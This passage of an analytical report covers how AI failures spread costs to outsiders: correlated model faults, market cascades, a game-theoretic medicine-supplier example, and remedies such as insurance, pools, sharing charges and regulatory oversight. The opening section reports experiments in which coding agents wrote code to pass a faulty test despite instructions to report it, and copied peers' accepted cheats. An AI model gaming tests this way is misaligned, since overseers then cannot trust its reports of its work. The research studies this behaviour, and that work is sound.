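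Mistakes can also spread between agents that do no trading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete, so cheating was a reliability failure.

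When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Checking the work afterwards gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because neighbours can also copy an agent that cheats early. The experiments that randomly assigned what agents saw are better evidence of cause. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings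 about the faulty test, 12% cheated after the same three rounds instead of 30%, so seeing other agents' messages can also damp a cascade.

The behaviour was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. No agent cheated on a second problem, which made up a third of the network sessions.

If one firm runs all the agents, it bears much of the cost of their copying. The cost becomes external when agents from different firms read the same code library or record. A firm that lets one bad piece of work into that shared source then raises the chance of failure (p in the accounting identity) at firms it has never dealt with.

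### The same conditions in a milk shortage

These conditions also apply outside finance. Suppose a wholesaler runs low on milk and every café in town uses an ordering agent.

| Condition | The agents damp the shortage if | They amplify it if |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | The wholesaler publishes correct stock figures | They all read the same false report that milk will run out |
| Speed | They wait for a delivery before ordering again | They reorder every hour while deliveries take two days |
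| Forced action | They can put off buying until supplies recover | A rule makes them stock up once supplies fall below a set level |
| Visible peers | They see a warning that the report was false | They see other cafés stocking up and copy them |

The size of a cascade also depends on spare supply. In Wang and Saxena's market, doubling the number of investors looking for bargains reduced the fall with DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 8.6%. A wholesaler with a large cold store could fill a rush of orders that would empty a smaller store.

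An assessor should probably look for forced actions first. The agents' settings specify them, so they are easy to find, and they can contribute to a cascade even when the agents use different models and have accurate information. False information is harder to plan for, because nobody knows in advance which false report the agents will believe.

### Telling a finding from an artefact

A simulation can produce a cascade because its designer built one in, and the first place to check is the agents' instructions. In Vaid's experiments, 44% of lone agents cheated when they were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 6% of team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Part of the contrast between 7% and 94% therefore comes from wording. In a fairer comparison, where every agent got that sentence, one accepted cheat in the record still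 raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Wording also mattered in the study by Anand and colleagues, where agents withdrew less often when the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund.

Results from identical agents also call for caution, because real investors start from different positions. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their agents traded more alike because they started with the same cash and holdings and so hit their limits at about the same time. Wang and Saxena addressed a similar problem by giving agents different schedules, and the crash got smaller but didn't disappear.

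Changing the simulated market's assumptions one at a time also helps show which results are reliable. Kohli's combined remedy reduced the fall by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternatives. In some of Kohli's simulations, a wider range of views made market falls slightly worse, but that effect largely vanished when price changes were proportional to sales. The finding about the remedy therefore deserves much more confidence. Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents deepened the outsider's crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in each of 15 settings, but using a different model can remove the effect completely, as it did with Luna.

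Vaid's study ran many agents but tested them on a narrow range of tasks. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them did programming problems with a faulty test. Running another 20,000 agents would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show whether agents that order medicines or approve invoices copy one another in the same way. The models may also rank differently in other tests. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

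None of the market simulations used records of real trades by AI agents, and Kohli notes that such data don't yet exist at scale. Advisers could supply some of this data by reporting their agents' total sales on the day after the market falls. A regulator could then calculate κ for the real market from those totals and an estimate of how far such sales move prices.

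## Judging whether competitive delegation is a social dilemma

As the two cafés showed, failures that hurt other delegating firms can put the firms in a social dilemma, where each would welcome a rule that made everyone more careful. Failures that hurt outsiders can instead leave the firms in a harmony game, where they are content with an outcome that is bad for society as a whole.

The ten medicine suppliers from the section on simultaneous failures could be in either position. Suppose each supplier decides whether to let an AI model process its orders or keep using staff. Delegating saves a supplier $100,000 a year. The chance of a failure in any year, p, is 5%, which includes the 2% chance of a fault in the model itself. A failure costs the supplier $400,000, its customers $600,000 and bystanders $400,000. The supplier pays for 70% of its customers' losses and 25% of bystanders' losses.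 These recovery shares are invented, and they are much higher than the 6% in the airline example.

The supplier's expected cost is 5% of 920 (400 + 420 + 100), or 46, so it gains 54 by delegating. Each supplier that delegates also imposes an expected loss on outsiders of 5% of the other 480, or 24.

These figures leave out the shortages that occur when suppliers fail. Shortages cost 600 a year on average if all ten suppliers use one model, and 70.8 if they use ten unrelated models.

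### Three versions of the game

| | Case 1: one model, suppliers pay for shortages | Case 2: one model, outsiders pay half | Case 3: ten independent models, suppliers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplier, if all delegate | −6 | 24 | 46.92 |
| Each supplier, if none delegates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A supplier that alone delegates | 53.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| A supplier that alone abstains | −48.6 | −24.3 | −6.26 |
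| Outsiders, per supplier, if all delegate | −24 | −54 | −24 |
| **Society, per supplier, if all delegate** | **−30** | **−30** | **22.92** |

In case 1, the suppliers compensate hospitals for shortages from a common fund, to which all ten contribute equally whether or not they delegate. If all delegate, each gains 54 and pays 60 into the fund, for a net loss of 6. If only one abstains, it gains nothing and still pays a tenth of the 486 that the other nine cost the fund, so it loses 48.6. Delegating adds at most 11.4 to a supplier's own contribution, which is less than the 54 it gains, so each supplier does better by delegating whatever the others do. This is a social dilemma because all ten delegate, even though all would be better off if none did.

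The suppliers wouldn't want a complete ban, though. If K of them delegate, their combined gain is 54K − 6K², which peaks at 120 when K is four or five. The studies differ on whether such a game counts as a dilemma. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) considers only dilemmas in which full restraint gives the highest combined payoff. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) adopts Robyn Dawes's older definition, which requires only that everyone prefer full restraint to no restraint. Case 1 meets this older definition.

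In case 2, hospitals and patients bear half of the shortage costs. Each supplier now gains 24, outsiders lose 54 per supplier, and society loses the same 30 as before. The shortages are just as large, but the suppliers no longer have a reason to complain. This is very nearly a harmony game. The suppliers as a group would make 243 if one of them abstained, compared with 240 if all delegate, but the extra 3 is hardly worth negotiating over. It would disappear if outsiders bore about 53% of the shortage costs.

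With ten independent models, the game is a true harmony game. Each supplier gains 46.92 and outsiders lose 24 per supplier, so society has a net gain of 22.92 per supplier, but nobody compensates the outsiders for their loss.

Some game theorists would use a different name for cases 2 and 3. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) uses "deadlock" for a game in which defecting is best for each player and for the group. Cases 2 and 3 fit that definition if abstaining counts as cooperation, but they are harmony games if delegating does. Under either name, the suppliers have little reason to want a different outcome.

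One way to tell the situations apart is to imagine that the ten suppliers merge. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that the dilemma it describes disappears when there is only one firm, because that firm bears the whole loss. A merged supplier would delegate at four or five of its ten branches in case 1 and at nine in case 2. The best number for society is two or three in both cases, so a merger would remove most of the excess in case 1 and almost none of it in case 2.

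### Which numbers change the verdict

The next table starts from case 1 and changes one input at a time. It assumes that all ten suppliers delegate.

| Input | Value in case 1 | Suppliers break even at | Society breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from delegating | 100 | 106 | 130 |
| Chance of failure, with model faults still at 2% | 5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Customers' recovery share | 70% | 50% | No effect |
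| Bystanders' recovery share | 25% | Still a loss at 0% | No effect |
| Suppliers' share of shortage costs | 100% | 90% | No effect |
| Correlation between suppliers' model faults | 1 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Shortage cost when one supplier fails alone | 300 | 270 | 150 |

Small changes in the assumptions remove the social dilemma. If outsiders bear just over a tenth of the shortage costs, or if delegating saves 107 instead of 100, the suppliers are better off when all of them delegate than when none do. Reversing society's loss would take a much larger change. The suppliers' decision to delegate is also robust, since all ten would keep delegating unless the saving fell below about 57.

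The dilemma can end simply because customers recover less of their losses. If they recover less than 50% instead of 70%, each supplier is better off, but only because its customers bear more of the damage. An assessor who checked only for a social dilemma would mistake this for an improvement.

A supplier can find its own saving in its accounts and estimate its customers' losses from a sample of orders. The correlation and the shortage cost are much less certain. For society, the break-even correlation is 0.43, close to the 0.42 that Hossain and colleagues measured between models from different companies and the 0.48 implied by Ross and colleagues' panel experiment. Those two figures describe errors on the same test questions, whereas the suppliers' correlation describes faults in the same year. Its true value could be well above or below 0.43, so it is uncertain whether society gains or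 loses overall.

Insurers have the same difficulty. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an Aon executive's warning that insurers might absorb a large loss at one client but can't easily price correlated losses from the failure of an AI provider. Unlike a storm, which damages one region and can be compared with earlier storms, a faulty AI model affects every firm using it at once, and insurers have no obvious way to gauge how bad the damage could be. Existing theoretical models don't provide an estimate either. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers in theirs for illustration and calibrated none of them to a real deployment or market.

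*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that firms in the same sector can each make a reasonable choice of provider and together create a dependency that no firm can see from its own position.

Failures may also coincide less than case 1 assumes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider. If the suppliers' backups work in half of all model faults, the chance of failure drops from 5% to 4% and the cost of the shortage from 600 to 300. Before the cost of the backups, each supplier gains 33.2 and society gains 14 per supplier instead of losing 30.

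### Choosing a different model

A supplier can avoid a shared fault without giving up AI by choosing another model. Hedden and Raghavan consider this option a reason to worry less about monoculture. In the hiring models they discuss, an employer that finds its own information can hire good people whom the common algorithm missed, so employers will opt out of the common algorithm if it is poor enough.

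The medicine suppliers gain less from such a move. If one of them switches to an independent model while the other nine keep the shared one, expected shortage costs drop by about 106. In case 1, the supplier that switches receives only a tenth of that benefit, 10.6, so it won't switch if the independent model costs 25 more a year. But if all ten switched, each would save 52.9 in contributions to the fund and come out almost 28 ahead. The choice of model is therefore also a social dilemma for any extra cost between about 10.6 and 52.9. If hospitals had to pay for all the shortages, a supplier would gain nothing by switching, however cheap the alternative was.

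### When abstainers lose business

The calculation so far assumes that a supplier that keeps its staff loses only the saving from delegating. It might also lose sales, because suppliers using AI can deliver faster or charge less. Suppose each supplier that delegates takes 5 a year in profit from each one that abstains. In case 1, the only supplier to abstain then gets −93.6 instead of −48.6. If all ten delegate, each still gets −6, because no supplier is left to take business from.

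Competition matters more when delegating isn't worthwhile on its own. If delegating saves only 40, less than a supplier's expected cost of 46, nobody delegates without competition. With competition, the first supplier to delegate takes 45 in business from the other nine, for a net gain of 38.4. The others follow, and the gains from taking business cancel out, which *The AI Layoff Trap* calls a "Red Queen effect". Each supplier ends at −66 if they share a model, and would still end at −6 if there were no shortages.

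Competition can also push prices down, which moves money from suppliers to customers. In case 2, suppose prices fall enough to cost each supplier 50. Each supplier then goes from a gain of 24 to a loss of 26, while the outsiders' loss shrinks from 54 to 4. The suppliers would now be better off if nobody had delegated, and society still loses 30. Whether the firms are in a dilemma depends partly on how much of their saving they can keep.

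An abstainer could also win business. In case 1, if only one supplier abstained, it would be the only one still working after a fault in the shared model. With a 2% chance of such a fault each year, it would have to make an extra $2.13 million in the year of the fault to justify abstaining. That is conceivable, since nine failures would cost hospitals $24.3 million, but few managers would give up a steady saving for a windfall that comes once in 50 years on average.

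### What published models assume

Several papers describe competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma or something close to it. Many of those dilemmas would exist even if AI systems never made a mistake.

*The AI Layoff Trap* is the clearest example. Workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the sector. Suppose automating a task saves a firm s and reduces the sector's total sales by ℓ. In a sector of N firms, the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N of its own revenue, so it gains whenever s exceeds ℓ/N, but the firms as a group gain only if s exceeds ℓ. Likewise, in case 1 a supplier pays only a tenth of the shortage costs it causes. With one set of illustrative values and many competitors, firms automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profit. Reliability plays no part in this model, because an automated task produces at least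 as much as a human one. More productive AI makes the excess automation worse, whereas perfectly reliable AI would end the suppliers' dilemma in case 1.

Dasdan also describes competition over output. A firm that becomes more productive could shorten its working week, but it does better by expanding, whatever its rivals do. Dasdan lists five conditions for a dilemma of this kind: several players, a choice that harms others, a private advantage in making it, an outcome that all the players like less than joint restraint, and serious obstacles to enforcing an agreement. Case 2 fails the fourth condition because the suppliers prefer universal delegation to none.

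*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race between two AI companies that choose between safe and unsafe development over an expected nine rounds. If both choose safety, each earns 1 per round, and if both choose the unsafe option, each earns 2. Unsafe choices increase a company's own risk of losing everything it has earned, but not the other company's. Leaving aside the prize for winning, both do better by being unsafe unless that risk exceeds 50%. Because failures in this game create no external cost, it can't show what bystanders lose.

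*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies whether developers can keep an agreement to slow down when they see one another's internal progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build by cheating. Something similar could happen among the suppliers in case 1. Suppose they all agree to abstain from delegating, and all delegate permanently once they catch someone cheating. A cheat gains 53.4 a year until the others notice, and then loses 6 a year. If they notice after one year, the agreement holds if each supplier values a dollar next year at 90 cents or more today. If they take two years, the figure rises to about 95 cents. Ten suppliers that keep meeting one another might meet these conditions, so case 1 needn't end badly.

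Only some of the models include shared mistakes in the payoffs. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring game depends on them. The guarantee by Kleinberg and colleagues of at least half the best possible total holds only if each source of advice is more likely to rank two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate that condition by any amount, the loss has no upper bound. This exception is serious for reliability failures because an AI model with a systematic fault may get the same comparison wrong every time.

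*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) comes closer to case 1. (The 2025 paper of the same name is by Cecchetti and colleagues.) In the model, investment firms choose between AI and human judgement, and AI systems make partly correlated errors. Universal adoption leaves everyone worse off only if the pressure to adopt what others use passes a threshold. This pressure can arise, for example, when fund managers fear losing their jobs if they depart from the consensus. There is no such loss when the errors are uncorrelated. The model also allows human skills to decline with disuse, so firms may be unable to return to human judgement even after the pressure eases.

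Some papers combine AI failures with other sources of external costs. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models people who rely on AI and gradually lose the ability to check it. Their reliance makes a shared failure more likely, reduces society's ability to catch errors, and raises the standard of output that everyone else has to match. Perfect AI would remove the risk of a shared failure but not the pressure to keep up. In Pinter's model, the shared loss comes from agents that divert capacity, not from accidental errors. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effects of delegating to AI among the questions that researchers need to model and test.

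*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does base its argument on failures, but the argument doesn't depend on a dilemma between firms. Like the café in the milk case, a firm skips a check when it expects its share of the loss to be smaller than the cost of checking. It would do the same if it had no rivals. Where harm is spread thinly and enforcement is weak, the amount worth spending on checks falls sharply. The paper does compare one group to players in a prisoner's dilemma, the experts whose corrections train the systems that replace them.

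## Remedies for the costs that still escape

If firms had to pay for all the harm they do to customers and bystanders, they would buy better checks, but ten of them might still rely on the same model. Suppose a new law makes every medicine supplier in case 1 compensate outsiders in full. Each supplier pays another $24,000 a year, so its annual gain from delegating falls from $54,000 to $30,000. A check that costs $12,000 a year and catches enough ordinary mistakes to lower the chance of failure from 5% to 4% becomes worth buying, because it now saves the supplier $14,000 a year instead of $9,200.

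All ten suppliers still delegate. The tenth to use the shared model adds 114 to expected shortage costs but pays only a tenth of that, 11.4, through the common fund. If they skip the check, each loses 30, which is what society was already losing per supplier. Shortages therefore need a different remedy.

| Cost that escapes | Remedies that can reach it | What those remedies miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' and bystanders' losses from separate failures | Compensation, insurance with premiums that reward care | Shortages when many firms fail together |
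| Losses from many firms failing together | Charges for sharing a model, tested backups, different models, oversight of suppliers | Most ordinary mistakes at a single firm |
| Losses from cascades | Pauses, limits on automatic selling or ordering, capital and liquidity rules | Harm done before anyone reacts |

### A charge for sharing a model

A corrective charge could make each supplier pay the nine tenths of its added shortage costs that it does not already bear. The first supplier to use the shared model would then bear a total cost of 6, the second 18, the third 30 and the fourth 42. With a gain of 30 each, two suppliers would use the model, a third would be indifferent, and the rest would keep their staff. Society gains 36 if two or three suppliers use the model, but loses 300 if ten do.

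This charge is hard to set because it depends on how many other suppliers use the model, and suppliers may keep that secret. A regulator could set one flat charge instead, but a small error in the amount would have large effects.

| Flat charge per user | Suppliers that use the shared model | Society's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −300 |
| 20 | 8 | −144 |
| 24 | 5 | 0 |
| 27 | 2 or 3 | 36 |
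| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator also needs to know how often the model fails. If the yearly chance of a fault were 1% instead of 2%, the best number of users would be seven. Past records would hardly help tell these rates apart, since the chance of ten years without a fault is 82% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one.

Faivre and Cen describe further problems with taxes on AI. Firms can move the taxed activity abroad or pass the cost on to someone else, and it is hard to define what counts as AI or to choose which company in the supply chain should pay. Governments do already know how to collect taxes, and the money could pay for oversight. But the taxes adopted so far are not aimed at the costs of AI failures. Virginia's lawmakers, for example, approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, which gives medicine suppliers no reason to choose different models if the models use similar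 amounts of power.

Changing who pays into the common fund would be simpler. If only the users of the shared model paid for its shortages, each would expect to pay 6K, where K is the number of users. Four suppliers would use the model and a fifth would be indifferent. With four users, society would gain 24, two thirds of the best possible result. Nobody would have to forecast the fault rate, because the fund would collect money only after a shortage. The users would need enough money to pay, though, since a fault at four suppliers would cost each of them $1.2 million.

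Another option is to charge the model's developer, which knows how many suppliers use the model and can fix its faults. Developers would resist this. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, they promise to cover some customers' legal claims but won't accept open-ended liability for everything that others build on their models. Ordinary mistakes should probably remain the supplier's responsibility, because the supplier decides how much to check.

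### Insurance that rewards care

When an insurer pays a claim, the victim recovers money but the firm may lose nothing. An assessor should therefore exclude the payout from the recovery share and count only the part of the claim that the firm pays itself and any rise in its premium.

Suppose a supplier under the full-compensation law pays 50 a year to insure its liability for outsiders' losses. If the premium is the same with or without the check, the check costs 12 but now saves the supplier only 4, its own share of the avoided losses, so it drops the check. If the insurer takes 10 off the premium for suppliers that run the check, the saving is 14 again and the supplier keeps it.

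Insurers in other fields offer discounts of this kind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. It recommends basing AI premiums on repeated tests of each firm's system, since past losses will soon be out of date. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

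It is less certain that insurance makes firms safer. The same report cites a German survey in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance, and insurers may turn careless ones away. The report also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped clients bury findings that could be used against them in court.

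Compulsory insurance could improve the incentives of firms that can't pay for the damage they might cause. In Shavell's example, a $3 million precaution cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 4%. The precaution would lower a fair premium for the full loss from $10 million to $4 million, so the firm would take it. This works only if the insurer can verify the precaution and is willing to cover $100 million. The AI policies described in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cover at most $50 million.

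### One fault, many claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects to pay $20 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, the total will rarely exceed $35 million. If they all come from faults in one shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 98% of years and $1 billion in the others.

The insurer would then need access to about $1 billion at all times. If investors want an extra 5% a year for providing that money, the insurer has to collect $50 million on top of the $20 million in expected claims. The premium rises from $20,000 to about $70,000 per firm, although no firm has become more likely to fail. Insurers call this accumulation risk. The concern is realistic because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

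Insurers have responded partly by excluding AI. Since 1 January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for US insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) quotes the exclusion, which applies to any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. US regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusion forms. Many older policies don't mention AI, so courts may have to decide whether they cover its mistakes.

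Other insurers have started selling AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* counts 14 products and policy extensions, based on insurers' public statements rather than the contracts. Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI models' performance since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. None of the public products covers a single fault that hits many insurers' clients at once.

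Insurers' coverage also bears little relation to recorded incidents. Seven products cover the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, yet a follow-up study found no such case among 3,054 public incidents. The cover may still be useful, because a model that slowly gets worse may never produce an incident that anyone reports.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. A firm with enough assets would still have a reason to prevent these failures, because it would pay for the damage itself. If a firm went bankrupt, its victims would get less than they would with insurance. Insurers and firms would also argue over whether the model or the firm's own instructions caused a mistake, and such disputes are often impossible to settle without detailed logs.

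### Pools and public backstops

Afroze proposes compulsory mutual insurance pools for finance, healthcare and employment, modelled on the clubs in which shipowners insure one another. Those clubs cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Large users of AI would have to join along with their suppliers. One suggested threshold is 10,000 employment decisions a year. Each pool would pay claims up to $50 million, the pools would share the portion between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover anything above that.

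Victims could claim from a compensation pool without proving fault. That would remove one of the main obstacles for rejected job applicants, though they would still have to find out that an AI system had treated them wrongly.

Members of a mutual pool can still all depend on the same AI model. The ten suppliers in case 1 do, even with a common fund, which is a kind of mutual pool. Afroze would base contributions on the scale of a member's AI use and on its safety practices, such as bias audits. Those contributions would encourage care, but they would also need to rise with the number of members that use the same model.

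Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but cost investors their money if a specified disaster happens. None exists for AI failures because nobody has agreed on a trigger. The length of a failure may be a poor guide to the losses, since a short period of wrong answers might cost far more than a long outage. Governments could cover the largest losses, as the US government does for nuclear accidents after insurers have paid about $500 million and the industry about $13 billion. Free cover would weaken firms' incentives to prevent failures, so a government would need to charge for it or demand safety measures in return.

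### Pauses in trading and ordering

A trading pause gives people time to check whether a price makes sense. US exchanges stop the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% early enough in the day, and they pause individual shares whose prices move too far from recent trades. The 2010 pause applied only to E-mini futures. European Union law also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading.

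In a 2025 report written as advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), Cecchetti and colleagues cite evidence that trading pauses reduce volatility once they begin, but that volatility increases sharply as prices approach the limit that triggers one. One likely reason is that traders hurry to sell before the market closes. China introduced a market-wide pause in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two of its first four days. Pauses also stop people from trading when they may most need to, and can drive trading to markets without pauses. Cecchetti and colleagues still expect that more pauses, covering more markets, will be needed as AI speeds up trading.

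No comparable pause exists for AI agents that order goods from many companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave strangely. To use them, someone would need authority over agents from different firms and a way to tell a malfunction from a real emergency. More simply, each wholesaler could hold unusual orders for confirmation, as in the milk case, with an exception for urgent medicines.

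Pauses don't change the rules that make all the agents act at once. In Kohli's simulation, giving agents different settings for automatic selling reduced the fall more than capping their trades did.

### Capital and liquidity

Banks in the UK, the EU and the US must hold enough capital to absorb losses and enough liquid assets to pay people who withdraw money. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest extra capital for banks that use AI imprudently and a review of liquidity rules, since AI could make runs faster. They don't estimate how much either change would help. Both changes would make a bank more likely to survive an AI failure, but would prevent such failures only indirectly, by making careless use of AI more expensive.

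Applying the same idea to the medicine suppliers would be too expensive. If all ten fail together, the shortage costs $30 million, so each supplier would have to keep $3 million available. Doing so would cost an extra 5% a year, or $150,000 per supplier, which is more than the $100,000 each saves by delegating.

### Backups and limits on dependence

Suppliers tend to spend too little on backups because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a backup works in half of all faults in the shared model, and nine of the ten suppliers have none. If the tenth installs one, it prevents expected losses of 71, made up of 14 from its own failures and 57 in shortage costs. Even under the full-compensation law, the supplier saves only 19.7. It would refuse a backup that cost 30, even though society would gain a net 41.

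Financial firms already have to plan for disruption. UK rules make them set a limit on how long each important service may be disrupted and show that they can stay within it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required similar planning and testing since January 2025. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that the value of these rules depends on the quality of the backup. For example, a bank might replace its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and then switch the old rules off. Its plan may still list them as a backup, but nobody could use them. A real backup costs money every year because staff have to keep practising work they rarely do.

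The same paper describes a larger gap. The limits measure how long a service is unavailable, but an AI model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. The paper recommends also setting a limit on errors and regularly testing the model on cases with known answers. The reasoning is convincing, but the examples are invented, and there is no study of whether firms that do this have fewer losses.

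Limits on dependence would stop a firm from giving one provider too much of its work. Banks already face limits on how much they can lend to one borrower. DORA requires firms to assess the risk of relying on one technology supplier, but sets no maximum share. A limit on each firm could backfire as diversification by banks can, because all ten suppliers might split their orders between the same two models. A limit on each model's share of the whole sector would work better.

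### Oversight of critical suppliers

Regulators can also supervise a company that many firms depend on. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the financial system. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, reported that the first four came under oversight on 13 July. The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

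The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise the nine companies jointly. Banks and other financial firms remain responsible for choosing suppliers and planning for those suppliers' failure, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* explains. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms.

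DORA sets up similar oversight in the EU. The European supervisory authorities designated 19 technology providers for it in November 2025, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that this oversight covers only the providers' cloud computing and aims to keep their services running. It isn't designed for risks the providers create for the whole financial system.

In the medicine example, if oversight reduced the shared model's yearly chance of a fault from 2% to below about 1.3%, society would gain from delegation by all ten suppliers. At about 0.8%, one shared model would be as good for society as ten independent models with a 2% fault rate. Nobody knows whether oversight can achieve reductions like these, since the UK regime is only five months old. UK regulators are also seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial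 News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

Regulators also need to know whether different suppliers' systems make the same mistakes. DORA requires firms to keep a register of technology contracts, which can show where firms share a supplier but not whether different systems make the same errors. A regulator could send the same 1,000 test orders to all ten medicine suppliers. If each system got 5% wrong independently, any two systems would both fail on two or three orders. If their errors had a correlation of 0.43, they would both fail on about 23. The test would be fairly cheap, but it wouldn't show how often faults happen at the same time. No regulator appears to run such audits across firms routinely.

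### Whether existing rules are enough

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing tools are "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient, provided that authorities adjust them. They want stronger supervision, with the staff and computing power it requires. They also suggest making AI providers bear some of the losses their systems cause, which would first require clearer law on who is responsible. If insurers covered those losses, regulators would have to watch for a new concentration of risk among them.

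Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, they argue that supervision after the event no longer controls risk well when an AI system chooses how to do a task. A bank that uses a model may not know about a weakness the developer has found, and the developer doesn't know how the bank will use the model. Reed and colleagues would extend regulation to the whole supply chain and divide responsibility according to what each company knows and controls. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal could give Microsoft more duties.

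The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that dependence on a few providers and similar models may require changes beyond the present framework. They also based their conclusion on developments up to autumn 2025 and say that later ones might require an entirely new approach. Existing tools seem adequate for outages and some market cascades, but they are much weaker when many firms receive the same wrong answer, which causes no outage and may look normal to every firm.

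This debate is about finance. No supervisor has similar powers over the AI provider of a café or a medicine supplier, so existing financial rules would do little about most of the losses in the invented examples.

### Different models

If the ten suppliers could use independent models of equal quality, society would gain about 229 a year, compared with the 36 it gains when a charge limits the shared model to two or three users.

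Few suppliers would switch by themselves, though, and the alternatives may be worse models. If all ten suppliers delegated, independent models would do less harm than the shared one if their yearly fault rate were below about 4.8%, more than twice the shared model's 2%. But if the independent models' rate exceeded about 3.2%, society would be better off with no delegation.

Different vendors' models may also share errors. If the suppliers' faults had a correlation of 0.42, as Hossain and colleagues measured for test errors across companies, the gain from using ten models would shrink from 229 to about 7. A rule requiring different vendors could then cost more than it saved.

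Suppliers could get some of the benefit of variety by installing updates at different times. If five waited a week, a faulty new version would reach only the other five at first. If they noticed the fault within the week, the shortage would cost $7.5 million instead of $30 million. The developer would have to keep the old version available, and the suppliers that waited would go a week longer without any security fixes in the update.

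### Signs that a remedy is failing

Complaints are a poor guide to whether a remedy works, and a fall in claims may only mean that insurers have stopped covering some errors. A better test is to compare the changes a remedy should produce with what firms do.

| Remedy | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Compensation | A random sample of errors shows losses far above the refunds and damages that firms pay |
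| Charge for sharing a model | Firms pay the charge or buy the same model under another name, and as many depend on it as before |
| Insurance | Careful and careless firms pay the same premium, or exclusions spread to firms that couldn't pay a large claim themselves |
| Mutual pool | Contributions stay the same as more members adopt one model |
| Pauses | Selling speeds up near the limit or moves to a market without one |
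| Capital and liquidity rules | Requirements stay the same while withdrawals get faster or AI losses grow |
| Backups | Nobody has run the service on the backup in the past year, or the staff who could do so have left |
| Limits on dependence | Every firm meets its own limit by choosing the same two providers |
| Oversight of suppliers | Outages become rarer, but wrong answers still appear at many firms at once |
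| Different models | Firms change vendors, but their systems still fail on the same test cases |
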